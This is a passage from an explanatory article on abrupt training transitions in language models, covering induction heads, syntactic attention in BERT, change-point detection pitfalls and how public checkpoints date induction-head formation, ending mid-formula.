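# Natural training transitions with known mechanisms in language models: induction heads and syntactic attention

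## What a training transition is and why real ones need a known mechanism

A training transition is a change in a neural network's behaviour or internal structure that happens within a small part of its training. Language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, improve gradually on average during training, but some of their abilities appear within a short period. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues, 2023) treats "breakthrough", "phase transition", "break" and "emergence" as interchangeable names for these events, and other researchers write "phase change".

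In most reported cases, researchers have recorded little more than the jump itself. Two cases are better understood because researchers have also interfered with the internal structure that seems to produce the jump. In one, a model forms induction heads, which help it continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. In the other, BERT, an older language model that fills in missing words, acquires syntactic attention. Both happen in ordinary training on ordinary text, which makes them useful for testing methods meant to find the stages of a training run automatically.

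### The vocabulary of training

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every token that could stand at a given position. Autoregressive models are trained on next-token prediction, which uses only the text to the left of that position. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018), in *BERT*, train the BERT model on a different task. They select 15% of the tokens at random, mask most of them, and train the model to predict the originals using the context on both sides.

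The loss measures how badly the model predicts. For one token, it is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, so a probability of 37% gives a loss of 1.0 and a probability of 1.8% gives a loss of 4.0. Training consists of many thousands of steps, each of which computes the average loss on a batch of text and then slightly changes all the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) in the direction that lowers that loss.

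The number of tokens in a training step varies between projects. Pythia, a family of public models built for research on training (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023), uses 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens per step, or 2,097,152 tokens. A full run of about 300 billion tokens takes 143,000 steps. Chen and colleagues trained their BERT models on 256 sequences of 512 tokens per step, or 131,072 tokens, and the model had to predict only about 20,000 of those. A Pythia model has therefore had far more training by step 1,000 than one of these BERT models.

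Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of layers that pass along a list of numbers for each token. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on model internals, describes this list as a shared channel that every component reads from and adds its output to. The components of each layer are attention heads, which move information between positions, and a feed-forward block, or MLP, which transforms the information at each position separately. For each token, an attention head computes weights that sum to one over the tokens it can use, then adds up information from those tokens in proportion to their weights. Saying that a head "attends" to a token means only that the token's weight is high. BERT-Base, the smaller of the two original BERT models, has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. The Pythia models range from 48 heads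 to 1,440.

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one training step. When developers release many checkpoints from a run, others can measure the model at those steps but not between them, so they can date a transition only to the interval between two checkpoints. The seed is the random number that fixes the initial weights, the order of the data, or both. Runs that differ only in their seed show whether an event recurs or was an accident of one run. Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with something uninformative, to find out what the model loses.

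### How a steep change can vanish in an average

Suppose a model must learn fifty abilities, each governing 2% of the tokens in its training text. Before it learns an ability, its loss on the relevant tokens is 4.0. As the ability forms, that loss falls to 1.0 over 1,000 steps and stays there. The abilities form one after another, so the tenth begins to form at step 9,000, when the ninth is complete.

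| Training step | Loss on tokens needing the tenth ability | Average loss on all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0 | 4.00 |
| 9,000 | 4.0 | 3.46 |
| 9,500 | 2.5 | 3.43 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 3.40 |
| 50,000 | 1.0 | 1.00 |

On the tokens that need the tenth ability, the loss stays flat for 9,000 steps, and then the whole improvement comes within a thousand steps, or 2% of the run. The average loss falls by 0.06 in those thousand steps, the same as in every other thousand, so its curve is a straight line that shows no sign of the fifty abrupt changes. If ten of the abilities had formed in the same thousand steps, the average would have dropped by 0.6, which would be easy to see. A visible bump in the loss therefore means that a change affected many tokens or that several changes coincided, and a smooth loss is not evidence that nothing happened.

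The example is invented, but real networks trained on an artificial task have behaved in a very similar way. In *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on 500 puzzles at once, each with its own hidden rule and some far more common in the data than others. Loss on each puzzle plateaued and then dropped, but the drops came at different times and the overall loss declined smoothly. In *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue that language-model training is full of such concealed events. They group individual examples whose losses fall at the same time, splitting the loss further by the direction in which the weights moved, and then look for what the examples in each group have in common. Most earlier work instead picked a skill in advance and looked for a jump in it.

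A measurement can also make a gradual change look abrupt. Suppose a task counts an answer as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and that errors on the tokens are independent. If accuracy per token rises from 80% to 95%, the share of fully correct answers rises from 11% to 60%. Barez and colleagues accept that this effect explains some reported cases of sudden ability, but not all of them, since sharp changes also appear in continuous measures such as the loss on single examples. Researchers should therefore check any claimed transition on a continuous measure.

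### Why a detector needs an answer from elsewhere

A detector, in the sense used here, is a procedure that takes the record of a training run and returns the steps at which a stage begins or ends. The trouble is that most detectors return something whatever the record contains. Chen and colleagues locate a break in a curve *f* with the rule

break(*f*, Δ) = the step *t* that maximises [*f*(*t* + Δ) − *f*(*t*)] − [*f*(*t*) − *f*(*t* − Δ)],

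which picks the point where the slope increases most between the preceding and the following Δ steps. This is a sensible way to date a break that one already has reason to believe in. It cannot show that there was a break, because practically every curve has a point where the slope increases most. Given a loss that decays along a perfect exponential, with no event in it at all, the rule returns the earliest step at which it can be computed.

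A detector with a threshold can in principle find no transitions, but its result depends on the threshold chosen. *Phase Transition Frequency as a Training Time Predictor of Test Accuracy* (2026), a study of image classifiers, counts a transition whenever a measure of how well a layer separates the classes changes by more than 5% of its starting value from one pass over the data to the next. The study did not run a full sweep of other thresholds. The count can only grow as the threshold is lowered, so it depends partly on the choice of 5%.

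Statisticians have studied this problem in other kinds of data. In *An Evaluation of Change Point Detection Algorithms*, van den Burg and Williams (2020) asked people to mark abrupt changes in 37 real time series, such as prices, traffic and economic output, with dates and labels removed so that they couldn't rely on their knowledge of history. They then ran thirteen detection algorithms on the series, plus a baseline that always reports no change. With default settings, nine of the thirteen scored below the baseline on the single-variable series, as measured by the F1 score, which balances false alarms against misses. None beat it by a statistically significant margin. Many of the methods apparently return a lot of false alarms. Some did far better when the experimenters chose the settings that best matched the human marks, with one rising from 0.12 to 0.69, but an analyst who doesn't already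 know where the changes are can't choose settings this way.

Van den Burg and Williams also object to running a detector and then looking for known events near the boundaries it found, a practice just as common in work on training dynamics. A detector can easily pass this test by luck. If it placed twenty boundaries at random in a run with 154 checkpoints, at least one would fall within two checkpoints of a given event about half the time.

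A fair test therefore needs a change that can be dated without using the detector's own input. It also helps a great deal to know the cause. When researchers know which structure produces an ability, they can measure that structure directly at each checkpoint and date its formation before checking whether a detector working from the loss curve or the weights finds the same interval. Without a known mechanism, the date just comes from another reading of a curve, and agreement may only mean that both procedures responded to the same fluctuation.

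### What toy tasks can and cannot supply

Such changes are common in small artificial tasks. The best-studied is grokking. A network trained on a task such as addition modulo a fixed number soon gets its training examples right, stays near chance on unseen examples for many steps, and then improves sharply on them. Barez and colleagues describe how researchers worked out the algorithm these networks learn, which uses trigonometric identities, and tracked its gradual growth while accuracy on unseen examples was still near chance.

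Toy runs also take little enough compute to repeat, so the transition can be dated as precisely as needed. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) describes a procedure that first scans each run every 100 steps without saving anything, then retrains the network from the same seed, saves it at the steps of interest, and checks that the copy matches. The dates still needed a convention, because some runs fell back below the threshold of 0.95 long after they had grokked, and a rule based only on the current value would have placed those late checkpoints before the transition.

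It is much less clear whether success on such tasks is evidence about language models. Barez and colleagues point to differences in dataset size, weight decay (a pressure towards small weights) and the number of passes over the data, and they note that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings carry over to large-scale pretraining. The Pythia models trained on the standard version of their text collection make less than one full pass over it, while grokking networks train on a small set of examples many times. Text is also noisier, because each batch contains a new mixture of subjects and styles.

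The number of things being learned at once may matter most. In the 500-puzzle task, each example depends on a single skill. In real text, Michaud and colleagues found that the loss on some tokens dropped at one point, but more typically it improved at several. The parallel is loose because they were comparing models of different sizes, not steps within one training run. Finding one tall step on a flat line is an easy test for a detector, which must also find the same kind of step while hundreds of other changes are under way.

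### The two natural cases

Induction heads occur in autoregressive transformers. If token A was followed by B earlier in a text and A appears again, an induction head attends to the earlier B and raises the probability that B comes next. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, proposed that these heads account for most of what they call in-context learning, a model's tendency to predict better the more preceding text it has. The heads and in-context learning are measured separately. The test for induction heads uses repeated sequences of random tokens, where only copying can improve prediction. In-context learning is measured as the difference between the loss late in a text and the loss near its beginning.

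In BERT-style models, some attention heads come to specialise in one grammatical relation between a word and the word it depends on, although the model gets no grammatical labels. For example, one head attends from adjectives to their nouns and another from objects to their verbs. This specialisation is called syntactic attention structure, or SAS. Chen and colleagues studied when it appears and whether grammatical ability depends on it. They too measure the structure and the ability separately. They compare the attention patterns with linguists' parses of sentences, and they test the ability on pairs of sentences of which only one is grammatical.

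### Timing, structure and cause

Three claims about a training transition are easy to confuse but need different evidence: that something changed abruptly at a certain point in training, that a particular structure formed at that point, and that the structure caused the change in behaviour.

Measuring a model at successive checkpoints shows when a change happened. On its own, that timing is weak evidence for anything else, because many things change early in training. Barez and colleagues note that several kinds of attention head can acquire their functions in the same window, so a jump in ability during that window would coincide with all of them.

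Evidence of structure comes from measuring where a head attends and how its output changes the prediction. This evidence does not establish when the behaviour appears, because structure and behaviour can develop at different times. In grokking, for example, the internal algorithm grows gradually but the ability appears suddenly. Barez and colleagues add that a sharp jump can be the sum of many heads that each change slowly, in which case a search for a single component that switched on will fail even though the jump is real.

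Evidence of cause requires an intervention, and its timing matters. Ablating a head in a finished model shows that the finished model relies on it. Chen and colleagues regard this as limited evidence, for two reasons. The head may have become so entangled with other parts that removing it does damage unrelated to its supposed job. And a component that the model needs at the end was not necessarily needed for learning. A stronger test is to prevent, delay or encourage the structure during training and observe whether the ability follows. Even that is not conclusive, because a change to the training objective or the architecture may affect more than its intended target. "Verified mechanism" here means a structure that some intervention has tied to a behaviour, and the strength of the evidence depends on that intervention.

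By these standards the two cases have different strengths. Induction heads have the better evidence of structure, because in small models researchers can follow the computation through the weights. SAS is a pattern in where heads attend, which Chen and colleagues identify with a simple probe of the attention weights. The causal evidence for induction heads depends on model size. Olsson and colleagues grade their own evidence as strong for small attention-only models and mainly correlational for large ones. For SAS, the causal experiment intervenes on learning itself in a model the size of BERT-Base, though with only three seeds. The structure and the ability also appear at different times in BERT, so researchers can ask which came first. Olsson and colleagues place the structure and the ability in the same window for induction heads, so the order of events is of little help there.

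## How induction heads work and what ties them to a jump in in-context learning

An induction head depends on another attention head in an earlier layer. Anthropic researchers described the pair in 2021, after working out from the weights how a two-layer transformer without MLPs copies repeated text. Olsson and colleagues then looked for the same behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters and asked how much in-context learning it explains. The answer depends on the size of the model and on how one defines in-context learning.

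### The circuit on a short text

Suppose a model is reading the text "Petrov sat. Then Petrov", where the name consists of two tokens, "Pet" and "rov". It has reached the second "Pet" and must predict the next token.

An attention head turns the information at each position into three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. Leaving out a scaling constant, the weight that position *i* gives to position *j* is

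weight(*i*, *j*) = exp(*q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>j</sub>) / Σ<sub>m</sub> exp(*q*<sub>i</sub> · *k*<sub>m</sub>),

where the sum runs over all positions up to *i*. The weight is high when the query at *i* matches the key at *j*. Queries and keys therefore determine where a head attends, and values determine what information it moves.

The first head of the pair is a previous-token head. At every position, it puts nearly all its attention on the position just before and copies that token's identity into a separate part of the current position's vector.

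| Position | Token | What the previous-token head adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pet | nothing |
| 2 | rov | preceded by "Pet" |
| 3 | sat | preceded by "rov" |
| 4 | . | preceded by "sat" |
| 5 | Then | preceded by "." |
| 6 | Pet | preceded by "Then" |

The induction head is in a later layer. Its query at position 6 comes from the current token, "Pet", but its keys come from the predecessor information in the right-hand column. Only position 2 has "Pet" as its predecessor, so position 2 gets most of the attention weight. The value there carries the token "rov", and the head's output raises the logit of "rov", the raw score that the model converts into a probability. This procedure doesn't depend on which tokens are involved, so it also works on pairs that never occurred together in the training data.

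A single layer can't do this, because in the first layer the key at position 2 contains information about "rov" but not about its neighbour. A first-layer head can attend to earlier copies of "Pet", but it can't pick out the token that came after them.

In a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test of how much of a real head's effect this description captures. His group took two-layer models without MLPs and replaced the learned attention weights with ideal ones. For the previous-token head, attending only to the preceding token avoided 99% of the increase in loss that removing the head would cause. For the induction head, a simple rule (attend to the first token and to exact matches) avoided about 65%. Letting the rule also match on two preceding tokens raised this to about 75%. The simple account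 therefore leaves out about a quarter of the induction head's contribution.

Olsson and colleagues also saw evidence in OpenAI's GPT-2 of a variant of this circuit that uses token positions. The earlier head attends from the current "Pet" to the previous "Pet" and copies its position, and the later head adds one to that position and attends to the token there. The behaviour is the same, but someone searching the weights for a previous-token head would miss this variant.

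### Scoring the heads and scoring the ability

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour, partly because MLPs make it hard to read a circuit from the weights. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, the head must attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one (prefix matching) and raise the logit of whatever token it attends to (copying).

The prefix-matching score is the average share of attention that a head gives to the positions an induction head should attend to, measured on a sequence of 25 random tokens repeated four times. The copying score compares how much a head raises the logit of the attended token with how much it raises all logits, on a scale from −1 to 1. Both scores vary continuously, so the number of induction heads counted depends on the cut-off. Some of the larger models contained a few heads that matched prefixes well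 but had negative copying scores, so they are not induction heads under the definition.

The ability has its own measure, the in-context learning score:

score = loss at the 500th token − loss at the 50th token,

averaged over many texts. The score is negative when the later token is easier to predict, but it is usual to quote its size without the sign. Its unit is the nat, the unit of a loss computed with natural logarithms. A score of 0.4 nats means that the correct token gets about 1.5 times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, taking a geometric average. At 0.15 nats the factor is about 1.16.

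This score is an odd measure of how well a model uses context. After the transition, it is nearly the same for a two-layer model and one with 13 billion parameters, although the large model predicts better at every position. The large model gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, so its loss is lower by about the same amount at positions 50 and 500, and the difference between them barely changes. Olsson and colleagues also found that removing most heads other than induction heads raised the score. They suggest that this makes the model worse at ordinary prediction of some tokens that it can still predict by copying, so context contributes more.

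### What changes together

Olsson and colleagues analysed 34 models, with one training run for each. They trained the small models for the study and saved 200 snapshots of each. These models had one to six layers, some with MLPs and some without. Six full-scale models ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters.

In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score starts below 0.15 nats, climbs to about 0.4 between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then stays there. More than 75% of the final score appears in that window, which is perhaps 1–2% of training in the large models. Prefix-matching scores of individual heads rise sharply in the same window. The training loss also briefly falls faster, forming a bump that is the only part of the loss curve that is not convex.

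One-layer models never form induction heads, their in-context learning stays low, and their loss has no bump. Among the small models, the loss curves of deeper models first separate from the one-layer curve at the bump.

The changes on individual tokens also fit the mechanism. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models became much better during the window at predicting the last piece of "Dursleys", a name that had already occurred several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" in the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. An induction head should cause this error. The researchers admit that the passage is one anecdote, but they also compared losses on 10,000 tokens in the small models. Removing an induction head shifted those losses in roughly the opposite direction to the shift during the window.

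### From coincidence to cause

Two sharp changes are very unlikely to coincide in so many models by chance, so they are almost certainly connected. They could be connected even if induction heads don't produce the whole improvement.

One reason for caution is that the large models have only 14 or 15 snapshots each, so the timing is coarse. The developers saved the snapshots at doubling intervals, and in most of the models the next one after 2.15 billion tokens is at about 4.3 billion. Almost any changes between those two points would appear simultaneous.

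A scheduled change in the training procedure could also have caused the transition. Olsson and colleagues see no sign of one, but they put the transition in their small models at about 1 to 3 billion tokens, which overlaps with the learning-rate warm-up. Warm-up is the initial period in which the weight updates grow to their full size, and it lasted for the first 1.5 billion tokens. It may well affect the timing, but it can't explain the jump by itself, because the one-layer models went through the same warm-up without a jump.

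Olsson and colleagues themselves raise the most serious objection, which is that the window may be when a model first learns to combine its layers, so that later heads can use the output of earlier heads. Induction heads need this ability, but so would many other mechanisms. If they all formed at once, several of them could be responsible for the rise in in-context learning, and induction heads would only be the easiest to recognise.

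A much simpler network shows that this is possible. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random sources where the next symbol depends only on the current one. Networks trained on many chains formed induction heads, while those trained on few chains memorised them and used the context to recognise which one had produced the sequence. In both cases the first layer learned to attend to the previous symbol. The second layer then either matched on that information or averaged it over the whole sequence, so the same early component supported two ways of learning from context. These experiments don't establish whether anything similar happens in a language model during the window.

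#### Smeared keys

To go beyond observation, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that induction heads would be easier to form. In a "smeared key" model, each head mixes the key at every position with the key at the position before:

new *k*<sub>j</sub> = σ(α) *k*<sub>j</sub> + (1 − σ(α)) *k*<sub>j−1</sub>.

Here α is a learned parameter of the head, and σ maps it to a value between 0 and 1. When σ(α) is near 0, the key at "rov" encodes "Pet", the same result a previous-token head would produce, so a single layer is now enough for an induction head.

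If induction heads drive the jump in in-context learning, a one-layer model with smeared keys should show the jump, and a two-layer model with smeared keys should show it earlier than usual. Both predictions held, while ordinary control models trained in the same way behaved as before.

This result also bears on the shared-cause objection. A one-layer model has no second layer to combine with the first, so its jump can't come from a general ability to compose layers. Giving its heads access to the preceding token was enough to produce the jump. The experiment can't show which mechanism contributes most to in-context learning in a model that has other mechanisms available, and the researchers conclude only that induction heads are the minimal mechanism for a large improvement. They describe smeared-key models with one and two layers, so applying the result to large models is extrapolation.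 The change also gives every head information about neighbouring tokens, which a head might use for something other than induction.

#### Removing heads

The strongest evidence comes from ablation. Olsson and colleagues carried out more than 50,000 ablations across the small models and their snapshots, each removing a single head. The results they emphasise come from a two-pass method. They first run the intact model and record where every head attends. Then they run it again with one head's output set to zero, keeping the other heads' attention patterns as recorded. This measures what a head contributes directly through its output and excludes its influence on where later heads attend. A previous-token head contributes mainly through that influence, so ablating it has little measured effect, and the effect appears when they ablate the induction head.

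In small models without MLPs, induction heads accounted for almost all in-context learning, as measured by the score, from the start of the transition to the end of training. This inference is fairly reliable because the logits are close to a sum of the heads' separate contributions, and the one term that bypasses the heads depends only on the current token.

MLPs make the effect of removing a head harder to interpret. Removal may disturb an MLP that relied on the head's typical output, which would exaggerate the head's importance. It may also have little effect because another head supplies the same information, which would understate the head's importance. The small models with MLPs mostly gave similar results, with some oddities that the researchers could not explain. For example, one induction head in the six-layer model had the opposite effect on the score from all the others.

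The full-scale models were not ablated, because the compute needed for a complete set of ablations grows faster than the size of the model. The evidence for these models is partly a set of examples. Some heads in a 13-billion-parameter model pass the random-token test and also do something more abstract. One attends to the corresponding word when the same sentence appears in English, French and German. Another, given invented lines such as "gray pineapple: 3", where the number encodes a colour and a fruit, puts about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same category. These heads suggest that matching and copying can operate on meanings as well as on literal tokens, but they are a handful of hand-picked cases.

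Olsson and colleagues grade their evidence for two claims: that induction heads contribute something to in-context learning, and that they account for most of it. For small models without MLPs, they call the evidence for both claims strong and causal. For small models with MLPs, the evidence is strong and causal for the first claim but only medium for the second. For large models, they rate the evidence medium for both, with correlational and mechanistic evidence for the first and only correlational evidence for the second. They add that the evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning is better at the time of the transition than at the end of training, because the in-context learning score could stay constant while the mechanism behind it changes.

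### Few-shot learning and function-vector heads

Many people use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt. For example, given ten words, each followed by its opposite, a model may supply the opposite of an eleventh. Olsson and colleagues distinguish few-shot learning from what they measure and mainly study the latter, but later work often credited induction heads with both.

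Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, tested that in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They compared induction heads with a rival candidate, function-vector heads, whose combined output is a compact representation of the task called the function vector. Adding this vector to the model's internal state can make the model perform the task without useful examples.

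To find function-vector heads, researchers first average each head's output over normal prompts for a task. Then they shuffle the answers in the examples so that the prompt no longer shows what the task is, and replace one head's output with its average from the normal prompts. The head's function-vector score is how much this replacement improves the prediction of the correct answer. Induction heads are scored as usual, by their attention on repeated random tokens.

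Induction heads and function-vector heads are mostly distinct. In seven of the 12 models, no head was in the top 2% on both scores, and in the rest the overlap was 5–15%. The scores are still correlated. The top function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on induction score, and the top induction heads ranked similarly on function-vector score. Removing many induction heads will therefore also remove heads that carry function vectors.

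Yin and Steinhardt controlled for this by ablating one kind of head while sparing the top 2% of heads on the other kind's score. They tested few-shot accuracy on 19 tasks they had not used to score the heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still lowered it a great deal, and the gap between the two kinds widened with model size. The two kinds mattered about equally only in the smallest model, which had 70 million parameters.

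The comparison is slightly uneven. The function-vector score measures a head's causal effect on few-shot prediction, whereas the induction score measures only where a head attends, so we would expect the function-vector score to be better at finding heads that matter for few-shot tasks. Using new tasks for the evaluation reduces this problem but doesn't fully remove it. This imbalance doesn't explain why removing induction heads hardly differed from removing random ones, which is stronger evidence against the older view.

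Much of the original case survives because it relied on a different measure, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens. Yin and Steinhardt also computed this measure, which they call the token-loss difference. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected it more than removing function-vector heads, although the gap shrank as models grew. Below 160 million parameters, removing either kind of head had little more effect than removing random heads, whereas Olsson and colleagues found large effects in their small models. The methods may explain this discrepancy. Yin and Steinhardt replaced each removed head's output with its average, let later heads change where they attended, and spared any induction head that also scored high on function vectors.

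Induction heads may also matter more during training than afterwards. In the seven Pythia models that Yin and Steinhardt tracked, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 and function-vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy began to rise with the induction heads and then improved gradually. Some heads started with high induction scores and later became function-vector heads. Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads help the more complex function-vector heads develop, and they propose testing this by removing induction heads during training. Their results rule out a simple explanation of few-shot ability in large finished models, but do not overturn the abrupt rise in the token-loss difference or its link to induction heads. The causal evidence is still much stronger in small models than in large ones.

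### Why the formation is abrupt

Induction heads improve prediction suddenly, even though each training step changes the weights only slightly. The best explanation comes from small networks trained on artificial tasks.

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, trained two-layer transformers without MLPs to label images of written characters. Each sequence contained two images, each followed by its label, and then a third image from the same class as one of the first two. The network had to give the label for that class. Labels changed from sequence to sequence, so memorising them didn't help. The networks soon learned to choose between the two labels in the sequence, stayed at 50% accuracy for a long time, and then quickly reached 99.99% as induction heads formed.

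Their explanation is that the circuit has several parts, each nearly useless without the others. They illustrate it with a simplified model, which becomes simpler still if each part is a single number. Suppose the network must learn *a*, *b* and *c* so that their product equals 1, with the loss

L = ½(1 − *abc*)².

Training changes *a* at the rate (1 − *abc*)*bc*. If *a*, *b* and *c* all start at 0.1, the rate is about 0.01, because *b* and *c* are still small. If *b* and *c* were already 1, the rate would be 0.9, ninety times as fast. When all three grow together from 0.1, the loss takes about 8.1 units of time to fall from 0.50 to 0.38, and then only 1.4 more to fall to 0.04. The drop looks abrupt, even though all three numbers grow smoothly, because the loss depends on their product.

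To test whether real induction circuits behave like this, Singh and colleagues used a method they call clamping, which fixes part of the computation in its correct form from the start of training and lets the network learn the rest. Supplying perfect attention to the previous token barely changed the jump. Supplying the whole first-layer operation made the jump sharper, shortening it from about 200,000 training iterations to 75,000. When they supplied everything needed for matching, leaving only copying to be learned, the plateau disappeared and the loss fell along a smooth exponential. The loss also fell almost exponentially when the network had to learn only the part of matching that follows the first layer.

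Singh and colleagues conclude that three parts interact. The first layer must pass on the previous token, and the induction head must match queries to keys and copy the label to the output. Researchers had usually assumed that copying was easy and paid it little attention, but its importance became clear when Singh and colleagues varied the data. Adding more image classes made matching slower to learn without affecting copying, while adding more possible labels made copying much slower to learn without affecting matching. Either change delayed the jump.

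Removing one head at a time can make a head look dispensable even when it is fully capable of the task, as the same networks show. All eight heads in the second layer behaved to some extent like induction heads. Removing the strongest lowered accuracy by only about one percentage point, and removing any other made almost no difference. Yet the strongest head reached 98% accuracy with the other seven switched off, and the other seven together did equally well without it. Singh and colleagues also trained the network with only one of these heads available, and it learned the task in every case, but more slowly.

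Gibson and colleagues explain how such a circuit gets started at all. They reduce the network on their Markov-chain task to two main quantities: δ, the strength of attention to the previous symbol, and β, the strength of matching. Copying is built in, so it does not have to be learned. To a first approximation the two help only in combination, through the product βδ, and a network with both at zero would have no reason to move in one direction rather than another. A more exact calculation gives

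L ≈ L₀ − *c*<sub>β</sub>β − *c*<sub>δ</sub>δ,

where L₀ is the loss on the plateau and both coefficients are small and positive. Weak regularities in the sequences thus push both quantities slowly upwards from the start. Once they are large enough, the exponentials in the attention formula make the weights concentrate quickly on the matching positions, and the loss drops.

The researchers checked this by redrawing the second-to-last symbol of each sequence, which removed the regularity that drives δ directly. As predicted, δ then grew with the square of training time instead of in proportion to it, because β had to grow first. The theory also predicts that the time of the jump grows in proportion to *N*/log *N*, where *N* is the sequence length, when the network predicts only the final symbol. This held in simple two-layer networks. Gibson and colleagues caution that the more sophisticated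 optimisers and position encodings used in language models have effects the theory leaves out.

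## How precisely public checkpoints date the formation of induction heads

Induction heads form within the first one or two percent of a long training run, and most developers save few checkpoints that early. Public checkpoints can at best give a date bracket, the interval between the last checkpoint before the transition and the first one after its onset. Getting a finer date requires training the model again.

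Researchers have nevertheless published single dates for when induction heads form, and these differ. For the Pythia models, they range from 0.8 to 6 billion tokens of training. For OLMo 1B, an Allen Institute for AI model with about a billion parameters, they range from under 1 billion to 23 billion. Much of the difference comes from the rules researchers used to turn a curve into a date.

### What the checkpoints cover

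Biderman and colleagues saved every Pythia model at initialisation and then every 1,000 steps, which gives 144 evenly spaced checkpoints. Ten more fall at steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, for a total of 154. The gaps that matter for induction heads look like this in tokens:

| Neighbouring Pythia checkpoints | Tokens seen at each (billions) |
|---|---|
| Steps 128 and 256 | 0.27 and 0.54 |
| Steps 256 and 512 | 0.54 and 1.07 |
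| Steps 512 and 1,000 | 1.07 and 2.10 |
| Steps 1,000 and 2,000 | 2.10 and 4.19 |
| Steps 2,000 and 3,000 | 4.19 and 6.29 |

If a transition begins between steps 256 and 512, no analysis of the public weights can narrow down its start within that range of half a billion tokens.

OLMo has no public checkpoints before step 1,000; from then on, its developers released one every 1,000 steps. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) puts the first checkpoint of OLMo 1B at 2 billion tokens and the last, at step 1,454,000, at 3,048 billion. That is about 2.1 million tokens per step, nearly the same as Pythia. (Some researchers put OLMo's first checkpoint at 4 billion tokens, which presumably refers to a model with larger batches.) If OLMo 1B already has induction heads at step 1,000, they formed at some point in the first 2.1 billion tokens, and the checkpoints give only a latest possible date.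 The first public checkpoint comes even later, at 20 billion tokens, for OLMoE, a related model that uses only some of its weights for each token.

Two smaller sets of models have different early schedules. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (Michaelov, Levy and Bergen, 2025) analyses six runs of Parc-Pythia, a 160-million-parameter model, at steps 10, 20, 40 and so on, doubling up to 2,560. It also analyses ten runs of GPT-2 models, with early checkpoints that include steps 100, 200, 400, 800 and 1,000. Consecutive checkpoints are still about a factor of two apart, but each model has several seeds, so one can at least check whether induction heads form between the same two checkpoints every time.

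The formation of induction heads is no easier to date in the large models from the original study. Olsson and colleagues warned that they had only about 15 snapshots of each, so their reported window of roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is hardly more precise for these models than the gap between two consecutive snapshots.

### Three rules applied to one curve

Suppose the best prefix-matching score of any head in a Pythia model develops as follows. The numbers are invented.

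| Step | Best prefix-matching score |
|---|---|
| 128 | 0.02 |
| 256 | 0.02 |
| 512 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 0.45 |
| 2,000 | 0.60 |

The simplest rule takes the first checkpoint at which the score exceeds a threshold. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, used it to study why models match human reading times best at an early point in training. They preferred it to the rule that looks for the greatest increase in slope because it is less sensitive to small fluctuations. They don't state their threshold, but the choice can matter. On the invented curve, lowering the threshold from 0.1 to 0.04 moves the date from step 1,000 to step 512. The rule also always reports the upper end of the bracket, because the curve crosses the threshold at or before the first checkpoint that exceeds it.

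Another approach, used in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025), is to fit three connected straight lines to the curve, for the initial plateau, the steep rise and the final plateau. The onset is the first knot, where the initial plateau meets the rise. In the example, the line through the scores at steps 512 and 1,000 reaches the plateau value of 0.02 at about step 475. This method gives a single step instead of a bracket only because it assumes that the rise is straight. A curve that stayed flat until step 500 and then climbed more steeply at first would pass through the same five points.

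Fitting lines has the advantage of separating when the rise begins from how steep it is. If a change in the data makes the heads form more slowly, the curve crosses a fixed threshold later even though the rise started at the same time. A fixed threshold is also hard to use on models with very short contexts, because a head with only four tokens to choose from gives each one 25% of its attention on average. Aoyama and colleagues simulated heads with random attention and found that a score has to reach 0.72 to be clearly above chance with a context of four tokens, but only 0.16 with 16 tokens.

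Xu screens heads by selectivity instead of the prefix-matching score. He builds 2,000 sequences of 256 tokens, each containing a random pair AB once and A again later. A head's selectivity is its attention from the second A to the earlier B, divided by a baseline for the other positions, and a head passes if this ratio is at least 50. If the baseline is the average over about 250 other positions, a head at the threshold puts about a sixth of its attention on B, so the threshold for a single head is not especially high. But Xu dates a model's induction circuit to the first sampled checkpoint at which three heads pass, which can come well after the first head has formed.

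### A formula for the onset

The number of training steps and the number of tokens it takes for induction heads to form both depend on batch size and context length. Aoyama and colleagues showed this by training GPT-2 models of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, with 30 checkpoints per run. In one series they kept the context at 1,024 tokens and varied the batch from 4 to 512 sequences, and in another they kept the batch at 16 sequences and varied the context from 4 to 2,048 tokens. With larger batches or longer contexts, induction heads began to form after fewer training steps but more tokens.

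They summarise the result in a formula for the number of updates at onset,

U = e<sup>13.26</sup> / (B<sup>0.37</sup> C<sup>0.62</sup>),

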